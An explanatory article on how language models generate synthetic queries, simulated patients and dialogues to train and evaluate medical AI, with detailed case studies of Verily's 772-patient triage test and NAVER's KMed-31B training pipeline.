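# Using language models to write test and training queries for medical and other specialised AI systems

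## How a language model is used to write queries

A query is the search, question or opening message that a user types to an AI system. A synthetic query is one that a language model, called the generator, writes in place of a real user. Developers collect synthetic queries in sets of a few hundred to more than a hundred thousand, which they use to train or test a system. Medical developers do both for symptom advisers, hospital-record search and assistants that talk with clinicians.

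Researchers were generating test queries automatically before language models existed. In 1973, Cooper used word-frequency statistics to build artificial documents and queries for testing search methods, according to *GenTREC* (Türkmen, Kutlu and colleagues, 2025). *Document Expansion by Query Prediction* (2019) trained a neural network to predict the queries that a document would answer, then added them to the document to help a search engine find it. In *InPars*, Bonifacio, Abonizio and colleagues (2022) gave GPT-3 three examples, had it write a query for each of 100,000 documents and trained a search model on the best 10,000. Later that year, in *Self-Instruct*, Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022) used a language model to expand 175 hand-written tasks into about 52,000 training instructions. *Understanding Social Reasoning in Language Models with Language Models* (2023) then used model-written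 stories to test behaviour. By December 2025, Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025) had released *Bloom*, a tool that writes and scores a whole behavioural test from a description of the behaviour.

### Why developers want synthetic queries

Privacy is the obvious reason to have a language model write queries in medicine. Hospitals are often not allowed to send patient data outside the institution, as the KMed Team at NAVER (2026) points out in the *KMed-31B Technical Report*. The report's simulated consultations use only category-level counts from real conversations.

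A new product has no user queries to collect. Ventirozos, Armitage and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in car search in *Useful Diversity or Hallucinated Variety?*. The marketplace Autotrader UK had 13 million records of buyers setting filters for make, price and mileage. Language models turned a sample of those settings into sentences, which were used to train a plain-language search box.

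Even a busy service may lack the queries that matter most. *CG-Probes* (Řeháček, Dušek and colleagues, 2026) found 28 searches that reported a medical emergency and 2 that expressed suicidal intent among almost 80,000 distinct searches on a Czech cancer centre's website. Two examples are too few to train a warning system, let alone train and test one.

Cost is another reason to use a language model. *Health-SCORE* (2026) reports that HealthBench, OpenAI's test of health conversations, drew on 262 physicians over 11 months. *JHealthBench-L* (2026), which adapted 80 HealthBench cases for Japan, budgeted 60 minutes of physician time per case, at about 11,000 yen. At that rate, 1,000 cases would take 1,000 hours and cost 11 million yen, and those physicians were adapting finished conversations rather than writing new ones. Generating cases with a model is cheap by comparison, but medical test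 sets still need clinicians, which reduces the saving. In *MedMT-Bench* (2026), for instance, models draft the material and professionals edit it.

### From a plan to a finished query

A hypothetical hospital is building a symptom assistant. Patients will type in their symptoms, and the assistant will tell them to go to the emergency department, book an appointment or manage at home. The hospital will use a language model to write 10,000 queries for training and 1,000 for testing.

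Developers first plan what the queries should cover. Husain and Shankar (2025), in *What is the best approach for generating synthetic data?*, warn that simply asking a model for test queries produces generic, repetitive ones. They advise developers to list the dimensions along which users differ and write about 20 combinations by hand before having a model extend the list. The hospital's dimensions are the symptom, the correct level of urgency, who is writing, and how much the writer reveals. One combination is a head injury that is an emergency, reported by the patient, who mentions the crucial fact only in passing.

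The plan also sets the proportions of each kind of query. Emergencies are rare among real patients, most of whom have coughs and rashes, so the hospital decides that half of the test queries will be emergencies. *Patient-Facing AI System for Symptom Guidance Using Simulated Encounters and Physician Review* (Patwardhan, Verma and colleagues, 2026) weighted its cases towards urgent ones for the same reason. Such a test can measure how the assistant handles emergencies, but its overall error rate is a poor estimate of the error rate in daily use. Suppose the assistant gets 6% of emergencies and 1% of other queries wrong. It would err on 3.5% of the test queries, but on only 1.1% of messages in a clinic where 2% are emergencies.

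Next the generator needs a seed, which is material such as a topic, a guideline, a patient record or an example query that steers what it writes. Patwardhan and colleagues used published protocols for telephone triage, while Cahoon, Stanwyck and colleagues (2026), in *A Living Benchmark for Information Retrieval from Electronic Health Records*, used de-identified hospital notes. For a general search test, the *Overview of the TREC 2023 deep learning track* (2025) describes drawing 1,000 text passages at random, scoring them for quality with GPT-4 and using those that passed as seeds. Each choice has a drawback. A guideline provides a known right answer but uses a professional's vocabulary, and a patient record brings back some of the privacy problem that synthetic queries were supposed to avoid. The invented hospital uses a rule from its own triage guideline as the seed: anyone on an anticoagulant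 (a blood-thinning drug) who hits their head needs emergency assessment, even if they feel well.

A persona describes the imagined user the generator writes as, and determines how the query is worded. The 60 personas in the Japanese *Safety Audit of a Large Language Model for Lay Self-Triage* differ in things like age, access to care, money worries, health literacy and trust in medicine. *PersonaChatBench* (2026) gives the same clinical facts to five personas and a neutral user, so that a change in the assistant's performance can be attributed to how the patient talks rather than to the illness.

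Quantity alone does not produce this variety. Lopez-Martinez and Bafna (2024), in *Detecting sensitive medical responses in general purpose large language models*, filled 40 sentence templates with drug names and disease codes and got 4.7 million queries, but these still sounded alike. They had Claude 2 reword them in the voices of five personas. Personas improve a trained system modestly, at least in car search. When Ventirozos and colleagues added personality traits to their prompts, the resulting search model gained between 1.1 and 2.1 points out of 100 in four matched comparisons. The hospital's persona for the head injury is a 71-year-old retired bus driver who types little and hates to make a fuss.

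The generator then writes the queries, and its instruction can be quite short. In one instruction, *NodeSyn* (2026) requests ten "unique, realistic user prompts" that seek medical advice, each in a different persona's voice and with a specific symptom. The generator returns this query for the bus driver: "hit my head on the cupboard yesterday, bit of a headache today. im on apixaban, can i take ibuprofen". If the hospital wanted whole conversations, it would have a model keep playing the patient and disclose facts from a private list as the assistant asks about them.

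Some drafts read well but no longer match their seed. Ventirozos and colleagues examined 927 synthetic queries that all of their trained search models got wrong. A panel of three LLM judges (language models that label or mark queries or answers) found that 37% of these did not match the filter settings they were generated from, most often because they left out a constraint. The same mistake would be serious in the hospital. Another draft of the bus driver's message leaves out the apixaban, and without the drug nothing in the message justifies the label "emergency". The hospital therefore has an LLM judge assign an urgency to each draft without seeing the intended one, and discards the draft if the two disagree.

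Filters of this kind discard many good items. *RARE* (2026), a project on search tests in finance, law and patents, compared two LLM filters with human judgments on 480 items. The filters caught 90% and 84% of the items that people rejected, but only slightly more than half of the items they discarded were ones that people had also rejected. This is a reasonable trade-off for a test set because the generator can easily replace a lost query.

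The next step is to remove repeats, because a language model tends to return to the same scenarios. Wang and colleagues kept a new instruction only if its word overlap with every earlier one was below 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1. The hospital finds a second query about an elderly man on apixaban who has hit his head on a kitchen shelf, and deletes it. A word-overlap check would have missed this repeat if the model had worded it differently, and a test with many such repeats covers fewer situations than its size suggests.

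A random split does not fully separate training queries from test queries. If the hospital split its 11,000 queries at random, queries written from the same line of the guideline would land in both sets, and the assistant could score well by recalling a near-copy. Řeháček and colleagues instead assigned each cluster of related searches to only one set. When the hospital does this, every query about head injuries in patients taking blood thinners goes into the test set, and the assistant gets no training on that danger. A hospital might therefore reasonably keep the topic in both sets and separate only the individual patients, although this makes the test easier. With either method, developers still have to search the training data for overlaps that the split did not prevent, both in exact wording and in meaning.

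Experts then read all the queries or spot-check a sample. Two physicians reviewed every question in Cahoon and colleagues' hospital-records test. For *ObGynLongBench* (2026), three resident physicians each read the same 100 of 1,500 items. At the invented hospital, emergency physicians read all 1,000 test queries and spot-check the training set. One of them keeps the bus driver's message but changes "apixaban" to "blood thinners", the term her own patients use. Model-based checks do not replace this reading, and *PersonaChatBench* describes its own as construction checks, not clinician validation.

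Last, each query needs something to mark responses against. For the level of urgency, the hospital attaches a reference answer (the answer that counts as correct). In this case, it is to go to the emergency department now. Patwardhan and colleagues treated the triage protocol's urgency level as provisional and took the final answer from a vote of physicians.

There is no single correct full reply to the bus driver, so the hospital writes a rubric, a list of criteria for marking the assistant's reply. A reply earns points for sending him to the emergency department today, explaining the risk of bleeding and advising against ibuprofen, and loses points for suggesting that he wait and see. Comparing five assistants on 1,000 test queries, with ten criteria per query, takes 50,000 separate marks, so an LLM judge usually does the marking. The choice of judge matters because models differ in how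 closely their scores match human ones. Gupta and colleagues compared scores from 11 models with human scores on 40 conversations. The best model, Claude Opus 4.1, reached a rank correlation of 0.86 (1 would be perfect agreement), and the runner-up reached 0.75.

### Bad training queries and bad test queries

A flawed query does different harm in training data than in test data. Training can tolerate many flawed queries. An expert who checked 200 of the *Self-Instruct* items found only 54% valid in every part, yet training on the full set raised GPT-3's score on unseen tasks from 6.8 to 39.9. Those were general tasks and an early model, so a hospital should not take 54% as a target, but the result suggests that scattered errors in training data mostly waste effort.

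Consistent errors are worse, because the system learns them. If the generator's heart patients always describe their pain as "crushing", the assistant may learn to rely on that word. Training also gives the assistant no practice in asking about medication if the patients always volunteer that information.

Even scattered errors in a test make its scores inaccurate. Suppose 50 of the hospital's 1,000 reference answers are wrong. A perfect assistant would score 95%, while one that shares the generator's misconceptions could score 100% and look safer. A good test can expose a bad habit the assistant picked up in training, but nothing similar would expose errors in the test until the assistant is used with real patients. This is why the hospital divides physician time unevenly.

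### Four questions about any synthetic query set

The queries in a trustworthy set must first be correct, which means that each case makes medical sense and the attached answer is right. Correct queries can still be unlike real ones. In the car-search study, synthetic queries averaged 17.6 words and live ones 4.8. Queries written by people recruited for the study averaged 14.3 words, so using human writers was not enough to match the length of live queries. A system that handles full sentences may do badly on short queries such as "BMW 330i" or, for a symptom assistant, "head hurts".

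The third question is whether the test is independent of the training data. The hospital can only partly control this, because it builds on a language model whose earlier training data it may never see.

The fourth is whether the test is fair to every model that takes it. A generator belongs to a model family, a line of models from one developer such as GPT, Claude or Gemini, and its questions may be easier for other models in that family than for models outside it. *Towards Understanding Bias in Synthetic Data for Evaluation* (2025) reported that nobody had analysed the biases that synthetic test collections bring into the evaluation of search systems. The choice of generator does affect the content of the questions. When Gupta and colleagues had different models write political test queries from the same description, GPT-5 produced largely neutral ones and Grok 4 produced more with a Democratic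 slant than any other model. Experiments conflict on whether such differences also raise the scores of the generator's own family.

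## Test cases for a symptom-guidance tool: Verily's 772 synthetic patients

Verily, a health technology company, makes a Personal Health Assistant much like the invented hospital's. It asks follow-up questions about a user's symptom, then recommends immediate care, a non-urgent appointment or care at home. In a study published in *JMIR Formative Research* in August 2026, Patwardhan and colleagues froze one version of the assistant and tested it on 772 synthetic patients. It kept needless escalation within the limit set in advance, but failed the other two tests because it missed too many urgent and non-urgent cases. All the authors worked for Verily and held equity in it, so the reported failures are more credible than a pass on all three tests would have been.

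The authors call this a test before deployment, although consumers could already use a similar feature. Verily (2026) announced a beta version of symptom assessment in its US app on 12 March. The frozen version ran on a release of OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini dated 17 March, so it was probably not the version that launched. The authors do not explain how the two versions are related.

### From a nurses' handbook to 800 patients

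Verily's team started from *Telephone Triage Protocols for Nurses*, a handbook by Briggs, and broke its logic into reusable templates for different symptoms and levels of urgency. They then varied each persona's social history, family history, past illnesses and course of the symptom. The invented hospital's equivalent would be a single head-injury template, filled in once for the bus driver and again for a young woman who takes the same drug after a clot. Verily's clinicians also added symptoms that are often harmless but can be serious in combination with others. With a language model's help, the team produced 400 urgent cases, 300 non-urgent ones and 100 suitable for self-care.

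Each case had two parts. The first was a vignette, a prose summary of the patient's symptoms, history and current medicines, with the main complaint in everyday language. Only the patient simulator, a language model that plays the patient, received the vignette. The second part, which the assistant had from the start, was a set of record fields such as age, allergies, chronic conditions, recent laboratory results and a summary of medical visits in the past year. These fields did not include current medicines, so the assistant might have to ask about them.

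The simulator came from earlier work at Verily, and *AI Agents for Conversational Patient Triage* (Rashidian, Li and colleagues, 2025) includes its instructions. The simulator is told to open with the main complaint, mention one or two symptoms at a time, and hold back severity and duration until asked. It is also told to assume that the patient does not have any symptom the vignette leaves out. Two clinicians both judged the simulated patient's answers consistent in 97.7% of 519 conversations. They were checking how well the simulator kept to its script, not comparing it with real patients.

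One physician spot-checked 200 of the new cases for medical contradictions, unclear writing and hints that gave away the answer. The paper does not report how many failed. The researchers found 26 duplicates, with identical or nearly identical patient summaries, only during the final analysis. A spot-check is likely to miss duplicates because a random quarter of the cases would include both members of a matching pair only about one time in sixteen. Removing the duplicates and two patients under 18 left 772 cases.

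### Five physicians for each case

The physicians who voted on the reference answers were board-certified, had at least eight years of practice, and worked in emergency or internal medicine. The team assigned five of them to each case, from a pool of 11 for the first batch and 13 for the second. The paper does not give individual caseloads, but about 4,000 assignments split among 13 people would be roughly 300 each. Some reviewers ran out of time and the team had to reassign 332 cases, but every case received at least three ratings.

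Working independently, the physicians read the vignette, the record fields and the conversation, then chose a level of care without seeing the assistant's recommendation or the handbook's level. The most common choice became the reference answer, and a tie went to the more urgent level. For example, two votes for urgent, two for non-urgent and one for self-care made a case urgent. The main results exclude two cases that were classed as impossible to evaluate.

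This vote overruled some of the handbook's provisional labels. The team had built 100 self-care cases, but only 59 cases in the final set had self-care as the reference answer. Even if every excluded case was a self-care case, the physicians must have moved at least 11 others to a more urgent level. They also often disagreed about mild cases. The published subtotals imply that they were unanimous on only 5 of the 59 self-care cases, compared with 312 of the 406 urgent ones.

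The physicians disagreed so much that a single reviewer would have been a poor standard. The assistant's rate of missed urgent cases ranged from 0% to 16% depending on which physician it was compared with. Some of that spread arises because the physicians rated different cases, but it is wide enough that the choice of reviewer could decide whether the assistant passes.

### Missed urgent cases and needless escalation

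The authors set a separate limit for each kind of error, and the whole 95% interval had to fall below it.

| Error | Cases | Rate (95% interval) | Limit | Met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent case given a lower level of care | 28 of 406 | 6.9% (4.6–9.8%) | 5% | No |
| Non-urgent case told to manage at home | 56 of 305 | 18.4% (14.2–23.2%) | 15% | No |
| Non-urgent or self-care case given a higher level | 40 of 364 | 11.0% (8.0–14.7%) | 30% | Yes |

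Of the 28 patients with missed urgent problems, the assistant told 27 to book a non-urgent appointment and one to manage at home. The interval starts just below 5%, so the true rate could still be within the limit, but Verily failed to show that it was.

Most of the misses were in cases where the physicians disagreed. Where they all agreed, the assistant missed 3 of 312 urgent cases, or 1.0% (0.2–2.8%). In the other 94 it missed 25, more than a quarter. Borderline cases are where a patient most needs advice, so these misses matter even if the assistant sided with a minority of physicians. The rule for ties explains little of the problem. When ties went to the less urgent level instead, the assistant still missed 22 of 393 urgent cases (5.6%, 3.5–8.4%).

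Verily had designed its consumer feature to err in the other direction. In *Is your AI fit for healthcare?*, Cha, Masterson and colleagues (2026) describe repeated emergency checks and an adjustable setting that favours "see a doctor" over "self care" when in doubt. Patwardhan and colleagues do not report whether the frozen version used the same setting.

Whether the assistant passes the test for needless escalation depends on the mix of cases. It sent 17 of the 305 non-urgent patients (5.6%) to immediate care and told 23 of the 59 self-care patients (39.0%) to book an appointment. The test had about five non-urgent cases for every self-care case, so the combined rate was only 11.0%. If four out of five non-emergency users could manage at home, the same behaviour would give a rate of about 32%, which is above the limit. Test designers can correct for this if they know how common each kind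 of case is. *A Data-Driven Framework for Generating Population-Linked Case Vignettes from Nationwide Triage Data* describes a German project that starts from 3.2 million real triage assessments and weights each vignette by the number of assessments it represents.

Physicians also rated the assistant's other advice in the 377 cases that it had not sent to immediate care, and this time they could see its output. In 376 of those cases, a majority found at least one suitable diagnosis in its list of five possible conditions. But the list shared a condition with what individual physicians had written before seeing it only 76% of the time. Part of the gap may come from the matching software, which compared spellings and could miss synonyms. People also tend to accept reasonable suggestions they would not have made themselves, which is a good reason to collect reference answers before reviewers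 see a system's output.

### Taking the answer from outside the generator

Because a panel of physicians decides the correct answers, an assistant can't score well merely by repeating the generator's errors. If the generator wrongly classified a headache after a minor head injury as harmless in someone on blood thinners, it could still produce an odd patient, but it could not make "self-care" the correct answer for the bus driver. The handbook provides a different protection, since the dangers in the test come from it rather than from the generator.

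Some protocols are strict enough to supply the answers too. START, a method for sorting casualties after a disaster, assigns a colour according to whether a person can walk, how they are breathing, their circulation and whether they can follow commands. A casualty who cannot walk and takes more than 30 breaths a minute is always red. Hagiwara, Nonaka and colleagues (2025) had Llama-3.1-70B write 2,000 such cases for *Syn-STARTS* and used a program to check each colour against the vital signs. They chose a generator independent of the six models they tested. Advice to someone describing a symptom from home is less mechanical, as the split votes in Verily's study show.

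A guideline can also replace the generator entirely. In *From Guidelines to Guarantees*, Lundin, Nakakana and Chabot-Couture (2025) turned the World Health Organization's handbook on childhood illness into a network of linked symptoms, conditions and treatments, then used fixed templates to produce 432 multiple-choice questions from the links. One physician built the network by hand because language models could not reliably extract the logic of the handbook's flowcharts. This method is efficient, but an error in one link affects every question that uses it, whereas a mistaken vote in Verily's study affects one case. No second physician checked the links independently.

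Hospital records are a third outside source, and they make much larger tests possible. In *Beyond Acuity Accuracy*, Heerschap, Foote and colleagues (2026) tested two triage tools against reference urgency levels for 10,030 cases from MIMIC-IV, a database of hospital records. For lung cancer, *More Reasoning Is Not Always Better* (2026) describes LungCURE, a test that uses clinicians' decisions as the reference, whereas two other tests take their answers from guideline decision trees. Clinicians' decisions include their errors, but records may also show what happened to the patient afterwards, while a synthetic patient has no later diagnosis to check the physicians' vote against.

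The five votes also show only how the panel split, without explaining the answer. *Clinical Guidelines Evidence for Vignette Gold Standards*, a supplement to another triage study, gives guideline evidence and a clinical rationale for each of 39 reference answers, so readers can dispute those answers on their merits.

### Which models wrote, ran and marked the test

The assistant ran on GPT-5.4-mini, and physicians did the marking, with no LLM judge. In the body of the article, Patwardhan and colleagues do not name the model that helped write the cases, and they leave the details of generation to an appendix. They name the OpenAI models that helped draw the figures and check the manuscript, but not the model behind the patient simulator. Rashidian and colleagues did not name the simulator's model either, though they used OpenAI models for other steps, such as sorting patient records.

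It is therefore unclear whether the generator, the simulator and the assistant belonged to one model family. If they did, the assistant may have had an advantage that physician marking would not remove. Verily tested only one assistant, so its results could not reveal such an advantage. Checking for it would require running assistants from different families on cases from more than one generator.

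Using physicians to score the outputs was expensive, but a language model looks like a weak substitute for this task. Heerschap and colleagues had GPT-5.2 score triage outputs on the same six-point scale as clinicians, and the rank correlation between its scores and theirs averaged only about 0.19. The clinicians gave one of the two tools nearly full marks throughout, which left little variation for GPT-5.2 to match, but the correlation was just as low for the other tool, whose average score was 4.63.

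### What a patient built from a protocol never forgets

A case built from a protocol is likely to include the facts needed to apply the protocol, because those facts determine whether the case is urgent or mild. Real patients do not know the protocol and, as Cha and colleagues point out, may not realise which details matter medically.

The simulator partly solves this problem by holding details back, so the assistant has to ask good questions. But it answers those questions from a complete and accurate summary. A simulated bus driver would name apixaban whenever the assistant asked about his medicines, while a real one might say "just my usual tablets" or forget that a blood thinner matters. Verily's patients also had unusually full records. Every one had a medical visit in the past year, which the authors acknowledge would not be true of many young adults.

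Hagiwara and colleagues' disaster cases suggest that complete information can help models considerably. Their instructions required the generator to include the minimum facts needed to choose a colour. Claude Opus 4 got 92% of the synthetic cases right, compared with 66% of 54 cases written by experts, and GPT-3.5 got 85% compared with 57%. Two of the six models gained little or nothing. Three doctors who saw the two kinds of case side by side could not tell which was synthetic, so cases can look authentic to clinicians and still be much easier for most models. Completeness may not be the only cause, because the synthetic sets also used a smaller vocabulary, about 187 different words against 310.

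The same experiment is weak evidence that synthetic cases rank models correctly. Hagiwara and colleagues reported a correlation of 0.92 between models' scores on the expert-written and synthetic cases. Most of that correlation comes from one model, Mistral 7B, which did very badly on both. Among the other five models, the correlation is about 0.55. GPT-4 ranked first on the expert-written cases but tied for third on the synthetic ones.

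In Verily's study, the physicians read the full vignette, while the assistant had only the record fields and the answers to its questions. The assistant may therefore have missed some of the 28 urgent cases because it didn't ask the right questions, and others because it misjudged the answers. The study does not separate these two causes, although they need different remedies. Less forthcoming patients would probably increase the number of missed cases, but if the assistant responds to vague answers by sending more people to a doctor, they could instead increase the number sent needlessly.

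## Training dialogues for a medical model: KMed-31B

Verily used invented patients to test an assistant, and in November 2026 the KMed team at NAVER, a South Korean internet company, described using them to train one. The team had a language model write tens of thousands of medical conversations, called Synthetic Health Dialogue, and used them in training Google's open model Gemma-4-31B-IT. The resulting model, KMed-31B, scored 41.87 on HealthBench Hard, a set of 1,000 difficult conversations from HealthBench, compared with 22.95 for the original Gemma. In thinking mode, where a model reasons at length before it answers, KMed-31B scored 51.48 and the original Gemma 23.80. Adjusting for answer length removes almost two-thirds of the gain measured without thinking mode. The team does not describe having clinicians review the dialogues or comparing them with the test.

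### Cases from an exam, counts from real chats

The seeds come from the clinical skills test in the Korean Medical Licensing Examination. Korea redesigned this test in 2021 around encounters with standardised patients, who are people trained to act out an illness (Chung, Kang and colleagues, 2025, *A nationwide survey on the curriculum and educational resources*). The test's published objectives list 48 common presentations and tasks that a new primary care doctor must be able to handle. The KMed team left out breaking bad news and sorted the possible causes and case types of the other 47 into 180 families. Each case combines one family with randomly sampled patient attributes, which fixes the diagnosis or clinical situation before the generator writes any dialogue. Because the list consists of common problems, the library covers ordinary primary care well but is unlikely to include many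 rare diseases.

The team used HealthChat-11K to see how people type to a chatbot, which exam objectives do not show. It is a collection of 10,965 real English conversations that Paruchuri, Aziz and colleagues (2025) filtered from two large public sets of chatbot logs for *What's Up, Doc?*. Users sent only one message in 55% of the conversations and four or more in 18%. Some users left out facts that changed the answer. One asked how to lower a laboratory value and only later mentioned that a clinician had called it genetic.

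The KMed team took only counts from this collection: how often users engage in each of 46 activities, how many messages they send, how they follow up and how much context they give at the start. The dialogues can therefore reproduce how often people withhold information, but not how they word their messages.

The counts are approximate too, because they come from labels assigned by Gemini 1.5 Pro, and a human annotator judged 84% of its message labels correct. Paruchuri and colleagues also warn that some of the apparent patients may be students or researchers. For dialogues with clinicians, the KMed team used the frequencies of primary care physicians' questions that Ely and colleagues published in 2000, and US workforce statistics for the mix of specialties.

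### One dialogue from plan to query

A planner randomly samples the conditions for each dialogue. For example, it might draw a case of palpitations from an overactive thyroid. The patient is a 38-year-old teacher who wants lifestyle advice and will send three messages. Her first message is set to minimal disclosure, the lowest of three levels (the others are partial and full). The planner also assigns an action to each later message, so she will push back in the second and report a new result in the third.

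Gemma then describes the case as the teacher has experienced it, without the diagnosis. Her heart races at night, her hands shake, and she has lost 6 kilos since spring without dieting. Gemma also prepares a blood test result that the teacher will learn later. It shows almost no thyroid-stimulating hormone (TSH), which is typical of an overactive thyroid.

Next, Gemma writes the teacher's opening message, "how long after quitting coffee does the heart racing stop", and a private record of what she wants and what she has not yet mentioned. She hopes to avoid seeing a doctor and has left out the shaking and the weight loss. Gemma also writes the assistant's replies, but for these it receives only the conversation so far.

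At randomly chosen points, the team instructs the assistant to ask about missing information, unless a lay user has disclosed everything at the start. Here the assistant asks whether she has noticed any other changes. An answer can replace the planned action, so the teacher writes "lost 6 kilos since spring i guess, not dieting" instead of having her push back. The weight loss then comes off the private record, while the shaking stays on it. Her third message introduces the prepared fact: "blood test came back, TSH under 0.01. is that the coffee too?"

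The dialogue stops there, and the whole conversation becomes one training query. The model in training has to write the next reply. A good reply would connect the blood test with the weight loss and tell her that coffee does not explain them. It might also ask about symptoms she has not mentioned.

If the user were a clinician, Gemma would present the same case as a chart in clinical shorthand. Clinicians also have a private record, but the three disclosure levels apply only to lay users.

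### Planned facts and facts released on request

Other simulated patients volunteer less information. In *Active Evidence-Seeking and Diagnostic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), the model playing the doctor starts with the patient's basic details and main complaint, and must ask the right questions to get the rest of the record. The patient in *The Dialogue That Heals* (2025) answers a general question about symptoms with only the main complaint, leaving out its duration, location and severity. The patient in *TrustMed-RL* (2026) opens with at most two facts, but then answers every part of a question that the case file covers.

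With these patients, a model that asks poor questions gets less information about the case. The teacher in the KMed dialogue, by contrast, reports her blood test regardless of what the assistant asked. The training also ends after a single reply, so KMed-31B is trained to ask for missing information but never has to use the answer or deal with the results of a poor question.

These simulators also differ in how they handle symptoms the record doesn't mention. The simulator in *Active Evidence-Seeking and Diagnostic Reasoning in Large Language Models* may reply that the patient denies having the symptom, while *TrustMed-RL* allows a denial only if the case file explicitly rules the symptom out. The second rule is safer, since a symptom may be missing from the record simply because nobody asked about it.

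A planned fact may also fail to come up clearly in the dialogue. *K-Bench* (2026), a test of high-risk mental health conversations, therefore selected dialogues by what the finished transcript revealed, not by the case description. It also keeps its turn-by-turn disclosure rules secret so that other developers cannot train on them. The KMed team describes no check that its planned facts reached the transcript, so if Gemma had garbled the teacher's blood test, the dialogue could still have entered the training set.

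### How the dialogues train the model

Gemma has several jobs in this process, including marking the answers of the model in training, which is itself a copy of Gemma.

| Job | Model |
|---|---|
| Writing the users' messages and the assistant's earlier replies | Gemma-4-31B-IT |
| Writing example answers for supervised training | Kimi-K3 |
| Writing rubrics for the first reinforcement learning stage | Kimi-K3 |
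| Marking answers in that stage | Gemma-4-31B-IT |
| Writing rubrics and marking answers in the final stage | Gemma-4-31B-IT |
| Marking answers on HealthBench | GPT-5-mini |

For supervised training, in which the model learns to imitate example answers, the team had Kimi-K3 answer 50,000 queries, all from simulated clinicians. Kimi-K3 is an open model with 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Kimi's launch page, or about 90 times as many as Gemma. The team instructed Kimi-K3 to identify missing information that could change the answer, ask focused questions, state its assumptions and check the request for mistaken premises.

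Lay users appear only in the reinforcement learning that follows. Its first stage had 10,000 queries available, 5,000 from lay users (including any like the teacher's) and 5,000 from the clinician set. The published settings for the version without thinking, 200 steps of 36 queries each, imply that training used about 7,200 of them. For each query, the model writes 16 answers of its own, and the judge gives each a single overall rating based on the rubric. An answer's advantage is its rating minus the mean of the other 15 ratings, divided by the standard deviation of those 15 ratings. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

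A final stage reuses 2,000 queries and updates the rubrics as the model improves. Gemma compares the model's current attempts with answers from four other models, then writes weighted criteria. The reward is the weighted fraction of criteria an answer meets. If three criteria have weights of 5, 3 and 2 and the answer meets only the first two, the reward is 0.8.

In the first stage, Kimi-K3 writes each rubric from the conversation, without seeing the case file, so the diagnosis that the library fixed at the start is not used in marking. This is reasonable because it would be unfair to penalise a reply for overlooking the shaking hands that the teacher never mentioned. But the team could still have used the hidden diagnosis to check the rubrics. If Kimi-K3 misread the TSH result, nothing in the described process would correct it, whereas Verily's physicians could overrule the handbook.

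The heavy use of Gemma also limits the simulated users to misunderstandings that Gemma can write, and a Gemma judge may overlook the same errors as the model it is marking. Kimi-K3's answers and rubrics reduce these risks by adding another model's knowledge.

The dialogues seem to help other models besides Gemma. The team applied the same recipe to Qwen3.8-27B, which is from a different model family, and its thinking-mode score on HealthBench Hard rose from 35.64 to 50.14. The team mentions no second set of dialogues, so Qwen presumably trained on the ones Gemma had written. Gemma gained more, but it started almost 12 points lower, and the two models finished within 1.4 points of each other. This comparison can't show whether Gemma benefited further from training on its own writing.

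### What the dialogues added and what they cost

The team trained a separate specialist model for each kind of medical task and then merged them into one. The dialogue specialist's scores in non-thinking mode show how much each stage added. HealthBench Professional, the second test in the table, has 525 conversations that physicians wrote while trying out a chat assistant for clinicians.

| Point in training | HealthBench Hard | HealthBench Professional |
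|---|---|---|
| Gemma before training | 22.95 | 37.92 |
| After supervised training | 30.50 | 45.91 |
| After the first reinforcement learning stage | 42.97 | 58.08 |
| After the final reinforcement learning stage | 46.04 | 59.62 |
| KMed-31B, after merging the specialists | 41.87 | 50.20 |

More than half of the specialist's gain on each test came from the first reinforcement learning stage, which had a fifth as many queries as supervised training. However, these figures don't separate the effect of the dialogues from that of Kimi-K3's answers and rubrics. Separating them would require training another model with the same answers and rubrics from Kimi-K3 but on simpler queries, such as single questions that withhold no information, and the team reports no such experiment.

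The pattern of gains fits the design of the dialogues. KMed-31B scored 47.32 on the part of HealthBench Hard that tests whether a model asks for missing context, compared with 22.90 for the original Gemma. The accuracy score across the whole test rose much less, from 34.90 to 43.98.

Some of this improvement might have been possible without training. All four models that wrote answers for the final stage did better on HealthBench Professional when given Kimi-K3's instruction about missing information and mistaken premises. The team does not report how the untrained Gemma would score on HealthBench with that instruction, a comparison that would be informative and take little compute.

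Training on the dialogues also lowered some test scores. After supervised training, the specialist scored 5.61 points below Gemma on MedXpertQA Text, a set of difficult exam questions, and 3.16 points below it on questions about published clinical cases, even though the team had mixed multiple-choice questions into the training data. Fully Open Meditron, another medical model, had a smaller drop on exam questions after its developers added synthetic cases.

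Merging the specialists solved this problem. Without thinking, KMed-31B beats Gemma on all four multiple-choice tests, and with thinking it is never more than 0.16 points behind. But the merged model scored about 4 points lower than the dialogue specialist on HealthBench Hard and about 9 points lower on HealthBench Professional. A single model trained on all the tasks together kept more of the gains on conversations but still scored below Gemma on three of the four multiple-choice tests.

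### A synthetic test for a model trained on synthetic queries

Most of HealthBench's 5,000 conversations are also synthetic. According to Warner, Grandhi and colleagues (2026), who include the test in their *Medmarks* collection, a language-model pipeline wrote them from types of situation that physicians had listed. The others came from physicians' attempts to provoke bad answers and from common health searches. The developers filtered the conversations for relevance, realism and consistency, and physicians then wrote a rubric for each one. Training with model-written users could raise a model's HealthBench score simply because the test's users write in similar ways, and that gain might not carry over to real patients.

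HealthBench Professional is a partial check on this, because people wrote its conversations. KMed-31B gained 12.28 points there without thinking and 17.21 with it, so the benefit extends beyond model-written text. But about a third of the conversations are attempts to make the assistant fail. The score without thinking rose from 9.61 to 30.75 on those, which accounts for more than half of the overall gain, and from 54.11 to 61.32 on sincere requests. The writers were physicians, so the test provides little evidence about how KMed-31B would handle messages from patients.

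Warner and colleagues do not name the models that wrote HealthBench. If OpenAI's models wrote it, other GPT models might have an advantage on the test because they are related, and using GPT-5-mini to mark the answers could add to that advantage. This would affect KMed-31B's ranking against GPT models but not its gain over Gemma.

That gain shrinks when scores are adjusted for answer length. Longer answers tend to meet more criteria, so the team also reports length-adjusted scores for the versions without thinking. On HealthBench Hard, an answer loses 7.84 points for every 1,000 characters above 2,000, and gains points at the same rate if it is shorter. KMed-31B's answers average about 4,100 characters, and the published scores imply about 2,600 for Gemma's. After the adjustment, Gemma scores 18.50 and KMed-31B 25.25, a gain of 6.75 points instead of 18.92. KMed-31B also drops from first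 place to behind GPT-5.6-sol (41.21) and Claude Opus 5 (31.97). On HealthBench Professional, where the penalty is milder, the gain shrinks less, from 12.28 to 8.93 points.

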